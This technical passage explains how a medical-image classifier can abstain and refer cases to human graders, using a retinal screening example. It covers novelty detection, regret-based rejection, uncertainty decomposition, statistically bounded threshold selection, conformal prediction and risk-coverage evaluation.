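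When inputs have many features, an input can also have a high density without resembling typical data. Suppose a photograph has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a typical photograph, the squares of the features add up to about 1,000. A blank picture with every feature at 0 has a density about $e^{500}$ times as high, although real photographs look nothing like it. A density check would therefore accept the blank picture as the most familiar input possible.

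A distance check requires a definition of distance. Comparing raw pixels works badly because moving the camera slightly changes many of them without changing the eye. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the average and accounts for features that vary together. If darker spots are usually larger, with a correlation of 0.9, a spot two standard deviations above average in both darkness and size has a distance of 2.1. A spot two standard deviations above average in darkness and two below in size has a distance of 8.9. Each value is fairly common by itself, but the combination is very rare, and Varshney wanted people to examine rare combinations.

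The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training data form a single cluster. If the service trained on photographs from two cameras that render color very differently, the average lies between the two groups, and a new photograph that falls exactly there has a distance of zero even though no training photographs are nearby. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example avoids this problem, but then a single training photograph with dirt on the lens makes every photograph with similar dirt look familiar.

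Engineers often measure distance or density in a network's internal features instead of in pixels. This helps with shifted images, but distances between features can't reflect details that the network has discarded, the weakness the National Academies warned about. Some methods train the network so that its features preserve distances better. According to Turkoglu and colleagues, one of these methods, SNGP, doesn't transfer easily to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

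Even a perfect novelty detector would not find all of the classifier's mistakes, because the density ratio depends only on the inputs, not on the labels or penalties. An unfamiliar photograph may be easier to classify than a familiar one. Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic problem where they know the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data. They compute the ideal score for each of several tasks and use each score to reject 20% of the inputs. The score for total error rejects inputs where the data are noisy, the score for the avoidable part of the error rejects those where the fitted curve is wrong, and the score for novelty rejects those where training points are sparse. The overlap figures they report imply that the scores for total and avoidable error share about two-fifths of their rejected inputs, while those for total error and novelty share at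 most 2%.

The retinal service's novelty filter will send some unusual but easy-to-classify photographs for unnecessary review, because the service cannot identify them when it sets the filter.

### Abstaining on regret

Regret, the avoidable part of the error, is the learned model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor on the same input. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a predictor that abstains when its expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold, however noisy the data are.

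Since nobody knows the best possible predictor, they average over the possibilities that the training data leave open. An ensemble gives a rough version of this average. Let $H(x)$ be the decision based on the average probabilities, $h_m(x)$ the best decision if member $m$'s probabilities were correct, and $L_m$ the expected loss in that case. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( L_m(H(x)) - L_m(h_m(x)) \Big)$$

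and the predictor abstains when $\mathrm{Reg}(x) > c_r$, the cost of a review.

For the pale scar, the average probability of disease is 0.5, so without review the software would flag the patient at an expected cost of 5 units. If the correct member were known, the best decision would be to flag the patient at an expected cost of 0.1 units for the two members that give 0.99, flag at 5 units for the one that gives 0.5, and clear at 1 unit for the two that give 0.01. These costs average 1.44 units, so the expected regret is 3.56 units. This exceeds the review cost of 1 unit, so the software sends the scar to the grader. For the red dot, all the members lead to the same decision at the same cost, so the regret is zero and the software flags the patient itself.

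Franc and Paplham show that familiar measures of model uncertainty are special cases of the expected regret. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, the expected regret is the mutual information. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the expected regret is the variance of the members' predictions. Researchers already used both measures for other reasons, and the new framework gives each one a decision for which it is the best score.

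If the loss counts errors, the expected regret is the average of the members' largest probabilities minus the largest average probability. For the scar, this is 0.892 − 0.5 = 0.392. Hofman and colleagues point out that this version is zero whenever all the members rank the same class highest, even if one gives it a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95. That is reasonable for a designer who cares only about the decision, because every member leads to the same one.

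A regression example from Franc and Paplham shows how much a rule based on regret can differ from one based on total uncertainty. The task is to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$, which follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true average of $y$ is $0.5x + 1$, and the variance of the noise around it is

$$v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)^2$$

The predictor learns the line from ten examples. With squared error, total uncertainty is $v(x)$ plus the uncertainty about the line. One rule abstains when total uncertainty is above 2, and the other abstains when the uncertainty about the line is above 1.

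At $x = 0$, in the middle of the training data, the noise variance is 2.66. The rule on total uncertainty rejects this input and would still reject it after a million examples. The noise variance is above 2 for every $x$ greater than about −1.1, or about 87% of the inputs. The uncertainty about the line at $x = 0$ is about 0.27 for a typical sample of ten (a rough calculation that ignores the prior), so the epistemic rule accepts this input. The epistemic rule rejects inputs far from the ten examples, and it rejects fewer as examples accumulate.

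Franc and Paplham also ran 3,000 simulated trials on a similar problem with a cubic curve. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret across coverage levels for every size of training set. With few examples, the rule based on total uncertainty did nearly as well, because most of the total uncertainty came from the lack of data. With more examples, it became no better than a rule based only on noise. These results confirm the theory but are limited evidence of how the rules would perform in practice, because the epistemic rule minimizes regret, which was also the measure of success, and the simulated data matched the model's assumptions exactly.

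### What the reviewer can resolve

The choice between these rules depends on what happens to a rejected case. Let $A(x)$ be the expected cost that would remain even with the best possible decision on the photograph, so that the software's expected cost is $A(x) + \mathrm{Reg}(x)$. If the grader always finds the right answer, a review costs only $c_r$, and the service should reject when

$$A(x) + \mathrm{Reg}(x) > c_r$$

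This is the cost-based rule on total uncertainty. But if the grader sees only the photograph and reads it as well as anyone could, the grader faces the same noise as the software, so a review costs $c_r + A(x)$. Then $A(x)$ cancels, and the service should reject when $\mathrm{Reg}(x) > c_r$, which is Franc and Paplham's rule.

Half the patients with the red dot are sick, and nobody can tell from the picture which ones. Flagging all of them costs 5 units per patient. Sending them to a grader who has only the picture costs 6, because the grader also flags them all and the grader's time adds 1 unit. For the scar, however, a grader who has examined hundreds of scars lowers the expected cost from 5 units to 2.44.

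Most graders fall somewhere in between. They may know the patient's history or be able to order a second photograph. If such help removes a share $s$ of the cost $A(x)$, the service should reject when

$$s\,A(x) + \mathrm{Reg}(x) > c_r$$

For the red dot, this means a review is worthwhile if it removes more than a fifth of the remaining loss. A second photograph might well do that.

A rule based only on regret is dangerous if the reviewer can reduce the noise. On the day of 1,000 photographs with known probabilities, regret was zero for every photograph, so this rule would have referred nobody. The software would have cleared all 60 patients with a 5% chance of disease because that chance was known exactly, and the day's total loss would have been 980 units. The rule based on total uncertainty reduced the loss to 440, assuming graders make no mistakes. For the retinal service, total uncertainty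 is the safer basis for deciding whether to abstain, and regret is more useful for deciding where to send the case.

For the red-tinted photograph, the software's expected cost is 0.1 units and its expected regret is zero, so all of these rules accept the photograph unless a novelty check rejects it.

### Limits on both risk and regret

A designer may want to limit the total loss on accepted cases and also the part of it that comes from the model's ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues proved what the best rule looks like in that case. They maximize coverage subject to one limit on the selective risk and another on the selective regret, the average regret on accepted inputs. The best rule accepts an input when

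$$(1 - w)\,A(x) + w\,\mathrm{Reg}(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le w \le 1$$

Here $A(x)$ and $\mathrm{Reg}(x)$ are the true values, not a model's estimates. The weight $w$ and the threshold $\tau$ depend on the limits and on the input distribution.

The reason is that accepting an input uses up both limits. It adds $A(x) + \mathrm{Reg}(x)$ to the total risk and $\mathrm{Reg}(x)$ to the total regret. If the optimization puts a price $\nu_r$ on each unit of risk and $\nu_g$ on each unit of regret, the combined price of the input is

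$$\nu_r\,A(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_g)\,\mathrm{Reg}(x)$$

The multipliers $\nu_r$ and $\nu_g$ cannot be negative, so regret always has at least as much weight as data uncertainty. If the regret limit has no effect, $\nu_g$ is zero and the weights are equal, so the rule is a threshold on total uncertainty. If the risk limit has no effect, $\nu_r$ is zero and only regret matters. The same rule is optimal if the designer fixes the coverage and minimizes either the risk or the regret instead.

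Suppose a noisy photograph has $A = 1.2$ and a regret of 0.1, and a poorly understood one has $A = 0.4$ and a regret of 0.6. Their total uncertainties are 1.3 and 1.0, so a rule with equal weights would reject the noisy photograph first. With $w = 0.75$, their scores are 0.375 and 0.55, so the rule would reject the poorly understood one first.

If the reviewer removes a share $s$ of the noise, the rule has the same form, with $w = 1/(1 + s)$. The two weights are equal when the reviewer can remove all of the noise, and only regret counts when the reviewer can remove none of it. A designer who doesn't know what limit to set on regret could therefore start by estimating how much information the reviewer can add to what the photograph shows.

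The theorem also resembles Varshney's definition of safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. This is an inference from comparing the two works, and the fit is loose. Regret is part of risk, so limiting both risk and regret counts regret twice, whereas Varshney treats epistemic uncertainty as separate from risk. The theorem also assumes that the true regret of every input is known, while Varshney was concerned with harms whose probability nobody knows. The photograph with the red tint has high true regret, so the service would reject it under the theorem, but the service has no way to compute that regret. Finally, Varshney considers epistemic uncertainty only for outcomes bad enough to count as harm, while regret includes every needless appointment.

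### How well current scores find regret

Testing a score for regret requires the true class probabilities, and an ordinary dataset has only one label per image. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which many people had labeled each image, and treated the proportions of their answers as the true probabilities. One was CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They also used eight datasets from areas such as microscopy, plankton and tree species, and a collection of face images labeled with people's guesses of age.

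They compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, MC-Dropout and several single networks that estimate their own uncertainty. They ranked the methods separately on finding regret, on selective prediction (avoiding errors of any kind), and on telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To compare the rankings, they used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

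| Ranking by regret compared with ranking by | CIFAR-10H | Eight image datasets (median) | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

(The median leaves out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs, and the eight datasets have a single figure for unfamiliar images. The selective prediction figure is for networks trained on the full set of labels, except on CIFAR-10H.)

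On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images barely predicts its success at finding regret. Chance doesn't explain this, since the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93. The result does depend on the loss, however. The figures above use the logarithmic loss, and with two other losses the correlation between regret and detection performance was between 0.22 and 0.53. The retinal service should therefore test its novelty filter and its uncertainty score separately.

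Paplhám and colleagues attribute the 0.96 for selective prediction to the data, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a designer can ignore the distinction between total uncertainty and regret. On CIFAR-10H, about 69% of the networks' expected loss was regret, so the images with the highest loss were nearly always those with the highest regret. When they trained networks on every annotator's labels instead of one label per image, the networks came closer to the true proportions and less of the loss was regret. The correlation between the two rankings then fell to 0.25 on one dataset of tree photographs. The choice of rule matters more for a classifier that has learned nearly everything it can from its images, because most of its errors are unavoidable.

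By the theorem, a method with good separate estimates of data uncertainty and regret could handle any combination of limits by changing the weights. This could not be tested on most of the datasets, because one score was nearly optimal for every combination. On the two where it could, the tree photographs and a set of pig images, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 9% and 4% closer to the optimum than its better single estimate. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order, the weighted sums still scored 0.28 and 0.40. These results are optimistic, since the weights and thresholds were chosen using the test images. Current methods therefore seem to gain little from combining the two estimates, but the evidence comes from only two datasets.

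Estimates of data and model uncertainty tend to rise and fall together, and this may be accurate because the true values also correlate. Paplhám and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the true values on CIFAR-10H, which they attribute to classifiers often making avoidable mistakes on the same images that people find ambiguous. Earlier researchers had taken the correlation between estimates as a sign that the methods had failed to separate the two uncertainties.

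Judging by the benchmark, the rejected photographs with the highest regret are probably not the best ones for retraining the classifier. When the benchmark used the true regret to choose which images to label next, the retrained models were generally about as good as those from a random choice, or worse, on the seven image datasets large enough for this test. On the faces they were better than random, but choosing by standard scores such as entropy generally worked better on both kinds of data. An image can have high regret and still be so unusual that learning its label improves few other predictions. The service should probably keep one list of photographs for the grader and another for retraining.

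Human labels are an imperfect substitute for the truth, especially in medicine. If fifty graders all miss the same early disease, their labels will be wrong even though they agree. A retinal version of this benchmark would need later diagnoses as well as repeated readings of each photograph.

### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the two terms have to cover too many different things: how uncertain the model is, how much more data would help, how accurate the model is, and how varied the data are. As a result, researchers use one quantity as if it were another.

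Their main technical objection is that the mutual information in the entropy decomposition is only an estimate of how much a prediction's entropy would fall if the model had unlimited data, and it can be far off. Suppose the software has never seen a certain mark and treats every disease rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are average entropy and 0.28 are mutual information. If 99% of patients with the mark are in fact sick, learning this would reduce the entropy by 0.92 bits. If half of them are sick, it would not reduce the entropy at all. The estimate of 0.28 bits is correct only on average over all the possible rates.

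Bickford Smith and colleagues found such errors even in very simple models whose assumptions were correct. The errors shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000. This is a problem for a reject option because the estimate is least reliable where data are scarce, which is where the service relies on it most.

Mutual information can miss errors caused by a badly chosen type of model. Suppose a certain dot means disease in 5% of younger patients and 95% of older ones, and the photographs show the patient's approximate age, but the classifier is too simple to combine age with the dot. With equal numbers of young and old patients and plenty of data, all five members of an ensemble give every photograph with the dot a 50% chance of disease. The total entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, as for the red dot that nobody can read. A better type of model would have an entropy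 of only 0.29 bits on these photographs. The difference comes from the type of model, and more data of the same kind would never remove it, so it is neither noise in the data nor model uncertainty in the sense of a shortage of examples.

The supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty also depends on how the service collects its data. If 90% of the training photographs with the dot came from older patients, the same simple classifier would converge to a probability of 0.86, with an entropy of 0.58 bits instead of 1, even for the same patient. Bickford Smith and colleagues show more generally that the amount of uncertainty that data can remove depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected, and they propose defining it in terms of all three.

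Some definitions of regret include errors from a badly chosen model. Franc and Paplham assume that the true distribution is among those the model can represent, so their expected regret leaves these errors out. Paplhám and colleagues compare the classifier with the best possible predictor of any type, so their measure includes them. By this measure, flagging a younger patient with the dot has a regret of 4.5 units, because flagging has a loss of 9.5 and clearing would have a loss of 5. The service can calculate this regret only if it already knows the rates for each age group.

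Eyke Hüllermeier, whose work helped popularize the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, still uses it in a more limited form. In work with Hofman and others, he keeps separate measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but argues that no single version is best for every purpose. In their experiments, selective prediction worked best with total uncertainty computed from the same loss as the task. Mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the version based on counting errors was best for choosing which examples to label.

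Bickford Smith and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues both want researchers to start from the decision and its loss. The 2026 benchmark, which Hüllermeier co-wrote, also asks researchers to state which decision an uncertainty estimate should support. The two groups still disagree about whether the old terms do more harm than good. The example of the dot and the patient's age supports the critics of those terms, because a service that took "zero epistemic uncertainty" to mean "nothing more to learn" would stop looking for a better model.

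Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's own uncertainty does not reliably show whether to trust it, and that engineers have to compare its predictions with outside evidence. No score computed from the five networks would reveal the mistake about age, but the service could find it by comparing the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses, separately for younger and older patients.

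## Choosing the threshold on held-out data

The service can also use cases with confirmed diagnoses to choose its thresholds. The cost-based limits of 0.01 and 0.90 rely on the probabilities being correct, so the service has to measure how often the software is wrong on these cases at each candidate threshold.

### The steps in order

1. Set aside labeled cases that played no part in training the classifier or building its confidence score. They should have the same mix of patients as the clinics that will use the service. Each patient should appear only once, because errors on two photographs of the same person tend to go together.
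2. Freeze the software, run it on these cases, and record each score and whether the answer was right.
3. Compute the coverage and the selective risk at each candidate threshold.
4. Choose a threshold, either the one with the lowest expected cost or the one with the highest coverage within a risk limit.
5. Run the chosen rule once on fresh labeled cases to confirm the result.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, applied this procedure to CIFAR-10 with six separate sets of images. The classifier was trained on 45,000 images, and another 2,000 were used to choose which stage of training to keep. Of three sets of 1,000, the first was used to build a distance score, the second to fit combined scores and fix the candidate thresholds, and the third to choose among those thresholds. The remaining 10,000 were used for the final test.

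### Why confirmation needs fresh cases

When a service compares several thresholds on the same cases, the one that performs best does so partly by chance, so its error rate is usually higher on new cases.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect for a questionnaire on which a score above some cutoff suggests depression. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, and picked the cutoff that looked best in each sample. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21. Sensitivity, the share of depressed people the questionnaire detects, looked 6.4 percentage points higher on average in these samples than it was at the best cutoff for the whole pool. In samples of 1,000, the overestimate was 1.8 points.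 When they fixed the cutoff beforehand, the average error was below 1 point at every sample size.

Sensitivity suffered most because only about 10% of the participants were depressed, so a sample of 100 had about ten cases. The retinal service has the same problem. About 6% of the patients on its example day are sick, so even 1,000 labeled photographs contain only about 60 diseased eyes.

### How many cases a claim needs

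Suppose the true error rate on accepted cases is exactly 1%. The chance that $n$ accepted cases contain no errors is $0.99^n$, which is 5.004% for 298 cases and 4.95% for 299. A service that sees 299 accepted cases without an error can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For an error limit $r$ and a confidence of $1 - \delta$, the number of error-free cases is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1 - r)}$$

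For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 cases. For the one-in-a-billion requirement that the National Academies committee discussed, it gives about three billion.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below 1%. Only accepted cases count toward $n$, so at 80% coverage the service needs about 374 labeled photographs for the first claim and 3,744 for the second.

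A requirement of no errors at all is hard on good systems. If the true error rate is 0.3%, the chance of getting through 299 cases without an error is only 41%. A larger sample can allow some errors. If $k$ of $m$ accepted cases are wrong, the upper bound $U$ on the true error rate is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, U^j (1 - U)^{m-j} = \delta$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta$. With $k = 0$ it reduces to the formula above. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, it gives these test sizes:

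| Errors allowed | Accepted cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 4 | 913 | 86% |

The service has to pick a row before testing starts. If it begins with 299 cases, finds an error, and adds cases until the results satisfy some row, an unsafe system gets several chances to pass.

### Trying several thresholds

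Trying many thresholds also gives an unsafe system more chances to pass. If ten thresholds each had a true error rate of 1%, and the service tested each on its own 299 cases, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.5% for each. Each threshold then needs 528 error-free cases to pass, up from 299.

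Suppose the service has 2,000 labeled photographs, wants fewer than 1% of the patients it clears to have the disease, and considers four limits for clearing a patient:

| Clear if the probability of disease is below | Cleared | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper bound, uncorrected | Upper bound, corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 1,300 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
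| 0.010 | 1,520 | 5 | 0.33% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.030 | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

With the correction, the service can use 0.010 but not 0.030, even though the observed miss rate at 0.030 is about half the limit.

The service can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one set of cases and computing the bound for that threshold alone on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), on automated checking of mathematical answers, gives guarantees for both this method and the Bonferroni method. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step, so neither method is always better.

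The other way is fixed sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recommends when the risk rises fairly steadily as the threshold loosens. The service tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the table, all four uncorrected bounds are below 1%, so the service could use 0.030 and clear 200 more of the 2,000 patients.

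The service must fix both the method and the order of the thresholds before it sees any labels. If it switched to a fixed sequence because the corrected bound came out at 1.1%, it would again be choosing on the same cases. The strictest threshold must also accept enough cases. One that accepts only 200 can't pass even with no errors, and its failure ends the sequence.

Gogulapati used the Bonferroni correction for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With a 5% error limit and 1,000 images for choosing the threshold, the best entropy-based rule accepted 846 images with 15 errors, and the upper bound on its error rate was 4.03%. On the test images, it accepted 84.82% and was wrong on 2.05% of those. With only 250 images for choosing the threshold, the bounds were wider, coverage fell to 70.84%, and some of the other scores had no threshold that met the limit. When no threshold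 meets the limit, Gogulapati's procedure returns "not certified" and rejects everything, which is the right default for a safety-critical system. These figures come from one training run on one easy dataset.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv published an earlier method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, in 2017. It finds a threshold by binary search instead of testing every candidate. The user supplies $m$ labeled cases, a target error rate $r^*$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

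1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as the threshold, and accept every case that scores at least as high.
3. Count the errors among the accepted cases and compute the binomial upper bound, using $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, search the lower half of the remaining scores to accept more cases. Otherwise search the upper half.
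5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 25,000 cases, the algorithm runs 15 rounds, so it divides $\delta$ by 15 rather than by the thousands of thresholds it could have tried.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a ResNet-50 network. An answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. With a target error rate of 2% and $\delta = 0.001$, the system accepted 59.35% of the test images and had an error rate of 1.89% on them. When only the top guess counted, it accepted 25.85% at the same target. In 2017 they called the first result unprecedented. It now matters mainly as an early demonstration that a statistical limit can be set on the error rate of a network that has already been trained.

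The algorithm has two weaknesses. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) points out that a binary search may miss a threshold that meets the target, because selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. The last threshold can also have a bound above $r^*$, so a user has to check the returned bound.

The proof also assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on results from the same labels. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds doesn't fully account for this dependence. The effect is probably small, since the test error stayed below the bound in every reported experiment, but a safety case should use a method that fixes its candidate thresholds beforehand.

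### Conformal prediction with a reject option

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It uses a strangeness score, which measures how unusual a photograph would be if it had a given label, for instance its distance from the nearest training photograph with that label. The software compares this score with the scores of $h$ calibration photographs under their true labels:

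$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration photographs at least as strange}}{h + 1}$$

It keeps every label whose $p(y)$ is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a two-class reject option by accepting only sets with exactly one label. Here are three photographs with $\varepsilon = 0.03$:

| Photograph | $p$(no disease) | $p$(disease) | Set | Result |
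|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a healthy eye | 0.601 | 0.005 | No disease | Accept |
| Faint red dot | 0.251 | 0.181 | Both labels | Ambiguity rejection |
| Premature baby's retina | 0.003 | 0.006 | Empty | Novelty rejection |

The service can tell why an input was rejected from the number of labels in its set, but only if the strangeness score is sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A common score is one minus the class probability. Suppose 97% of the calibration photographs have a probability above 0.80 for their true label. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 then gets an empty set because both are below 0.80, although it is ambiguous rather than novel. The baby's retina, with an unwarranted probability of 0.97 for "no disease", gets one label and is accepted.

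The basic guarantee is that the set leaves out the true label with probability $\varepsilon$. An empty set always does so and a two-label set never does, so the error rate on accepted cases is

$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3% and, of 1,000 photographs, 10 get an empty set, 800 get one label and 190 get two. About 30 sets will leave out the true label. Ten of these are the empty sets, so about 20 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, or 2.5%. If only 500 photographs had one label, the rate would be 4%, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. A designer who reads $\varepsilon$ as the error rate of the accepted cases can therefore underestimate that rate. The service can still use the formula to estimate the rate from the set sizes, without diagnoses, as long as new patients resemble the calibration patients.

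The strongest version of the guarantee assumes that the software receives the true label after each prediction, which is unrealistic for screening. If a service calibrates only once, the limit holds on average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn, but may not hold for the set it did draw. *LEC* (2025) applies related methods directly to the error rate on accepted cases and describes its guarantee as the same kind of average.

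For a guarantee that holds with probability $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the predictor at a stricter level:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/\delta)}{2h}}$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a service that wants an error limit of 5% has to set $\tilde\varepsilon$ to 1.1%. For a limit of 1%, $\tilde\varepsilon$ stays at or below zero until there are about 15,000 cases. The published formula for the accepted cases then uses $\tilde\varepsilon$, but the derivation supports only $\varepsilon$. If 80% of the prediction sets contain one label and none are empty, the justified bound is 5 / 0.8 = 6.25%, while the published formula gives 1.4%. If the service only wants to limit errors on accepted cases, the exact binomial bound is simpler and needs much less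 data.

None of these methods guarantees that an individual patient is safe. An average error rate of 2% over 800 accepted cases could consist of 7 errors among 700 patients without diabetes (1%) and 9 among 100 patients with it (9%). Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a version that calibrates separately for each group, with groups defined by features such as age or sex. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, and the result is still an average within the group.

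The service can also calibrate each diagnosis separately. The software clears a sick patient only if it leaves "disease" out of the set, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for that label it clears at most 2% of sick patients on average. This limit suits a screening service better than a limit on all errors. It requires at least 49 sick calibration patients, because with fewer the smallest possible $p(y)$ is above 0.02 and the software can never rule out disease. At the example's disease rate, finding 49 sick patients takes about 800 labeled photographs.

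### When the graders can't read every rejected case

A threshold also determines how much work the graders have. If the software hands over 12% of 1,000 patients a day and each review takes five minutes, graders need ten hours a day. The number of patients handed over varies by chance, and on about one day in twenty it will exceed 137, or 11.4 hours of work. The 12% is also an estimate from held-out cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this with a single guarantee that covers both the selective risk and the share of accepted cases.

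Suppose the service has exactly ten grader hours and also wants an average loss of at most 0.4 units per accepted photograph. On the example day with known probabilities, meeting that loss limit required 150 reviews, or 12.5 hours. Ten hours allows only 120 reviews. At best, the software then accepts 80 of the photographs with a 2% chance of disease, and the average loss rises to 400 / 880 = 0.45 units, so no threshold meets both limits. The risk–coverage curve in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, which plots the lowest selective risk at each coverage, would show this conflict before launch.

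| Choice | Reviews per day | Grader hours | Average loss on accepted cases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more graders | 150 | 12.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 more paid hours a day |
| Screen 800 patients | 120 | 10 | 0.40 | 200 patients a day go elsewhere |
| Let a queue build | 120 of 150 | 10 | 0.40 | 30 more unread photographs each day |
| Accept more answers from the software | 120 | 10 | 0.45 | The service breaks its risk limit |

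The queue works only while the backlog is short. After 20 days it would hold 600 photographs, or five full days of reading. If graders cut each review to four minutes, they could read 150 photographs in ten hours, but they may make more mistakes when hurried. A better confidence score or a second photograph at the clinic could reduce the number of reviews without that risk, but neither is available on the day the conflict appears.

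The option in the last row is the easiest, because an engineer only has to change one number. But the people responsible for patient safety should make that decision, and the service should record it as a change to the risk limit.

### Separate thresholds and recorded reasons

The novelty filter needs its own threshold, which the service can set according to how many ordinary photographs it has time to review, say 2% of them, or about 20 a day. Held-out cases show which threshold would reject that share, and they don't need diagnoses for this. Their error rates are a poor guide to the threshold because the cases come from the usual clinics and include too few unfamiliar photographs to estimate how many dangerous ones the filter would miss.

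The service then uses the photographs that pass the filter to set the probability thresholds, with a budget of the remaining 100 reviews. If it tries four filter settings with each of ten probability thresholds, it tests 40 rules, and the Bonferroni correction then requires 666 error-free cases for a 1% limit.

Combining both kinds of uncertainty into one score would leave only one threshold to set, but in Gogulapati's experiment, adding a distance score to the largest probability and the entropy made the ranking worse. When each system accepted half of the 10,000 test images, the combined score let through 34 errors, compared with 8 for entropy alone. The distance measure was simple and the test contained no unfamiliar images, so the experiment doesn't rule out distance as a useful separate filter.

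With separate thresholds, the software can attach a reason to every rejection:

| Novelty filter | Class probabilities | Reason to record | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Between the thresholds | Ambiguous | Second photograph or another test |
| Rejects | Outside the thresholds | Unfamiliar | Check the camera, then find a suitable specialist |
| Rejects | Between the thresholds | Both | Treat as unfamiliar first |

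When both reasons apply, the camera check comes first because the apparent ambiguity may disappear once somebody has cleaned the lens.

The record should include both scores, both thresholds and the software version as well as the reason. If the service later changes a threshold, it can then work out which past decisions would have been different. The next calibration needs more than the rejected cases and their final diagnoses, because the binomial bounds depend on errors among accepted cases. The service learns about those errors only if it follows up some of the patients the software cleared.

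## Testing a classifier that abstains

The service has now chosen its thresholds and computed an upper bound on the error rate among the cases it accepts. That bound applies to one confidence score and one mix of patients, and it limits only the average error rate across the accepted cases. A tester also needs to know whether another score would do better, whether some groups of patients have a higher error rate than average, and what could raise the error rate after release.

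### The risk–coverage curve and its area

To draw a risk–coverage curve, the tester sorts $n$ labeled test cases by the classifier's confidence, highest first, accepts them one at a time, and plots selective risk against coverage. If $e_k$ of the $k$ most confident answers are wrong, the selective risk is $e_k / k$ at a coverage of $k / n$. With a good confidence score, the curve starts near zero and rises to the classifier's ordinary error rate at full coverage.

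The curves of two scores often cross, so researchers usually compare the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). This is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\, dc \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{k}$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. An error on the most confident case makes the selective risk 100% at the first point of the curve and adds 50 percentage points at the second. In a test of 1,000 photographs, that error adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error on a photograph in the middle of the confidence ranking.

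Their alternative counts accepted errors against all cases instead of only the accepted ones. They call this quantity, $e_k / n$, the generalized risk, and its area is the AUGRC:

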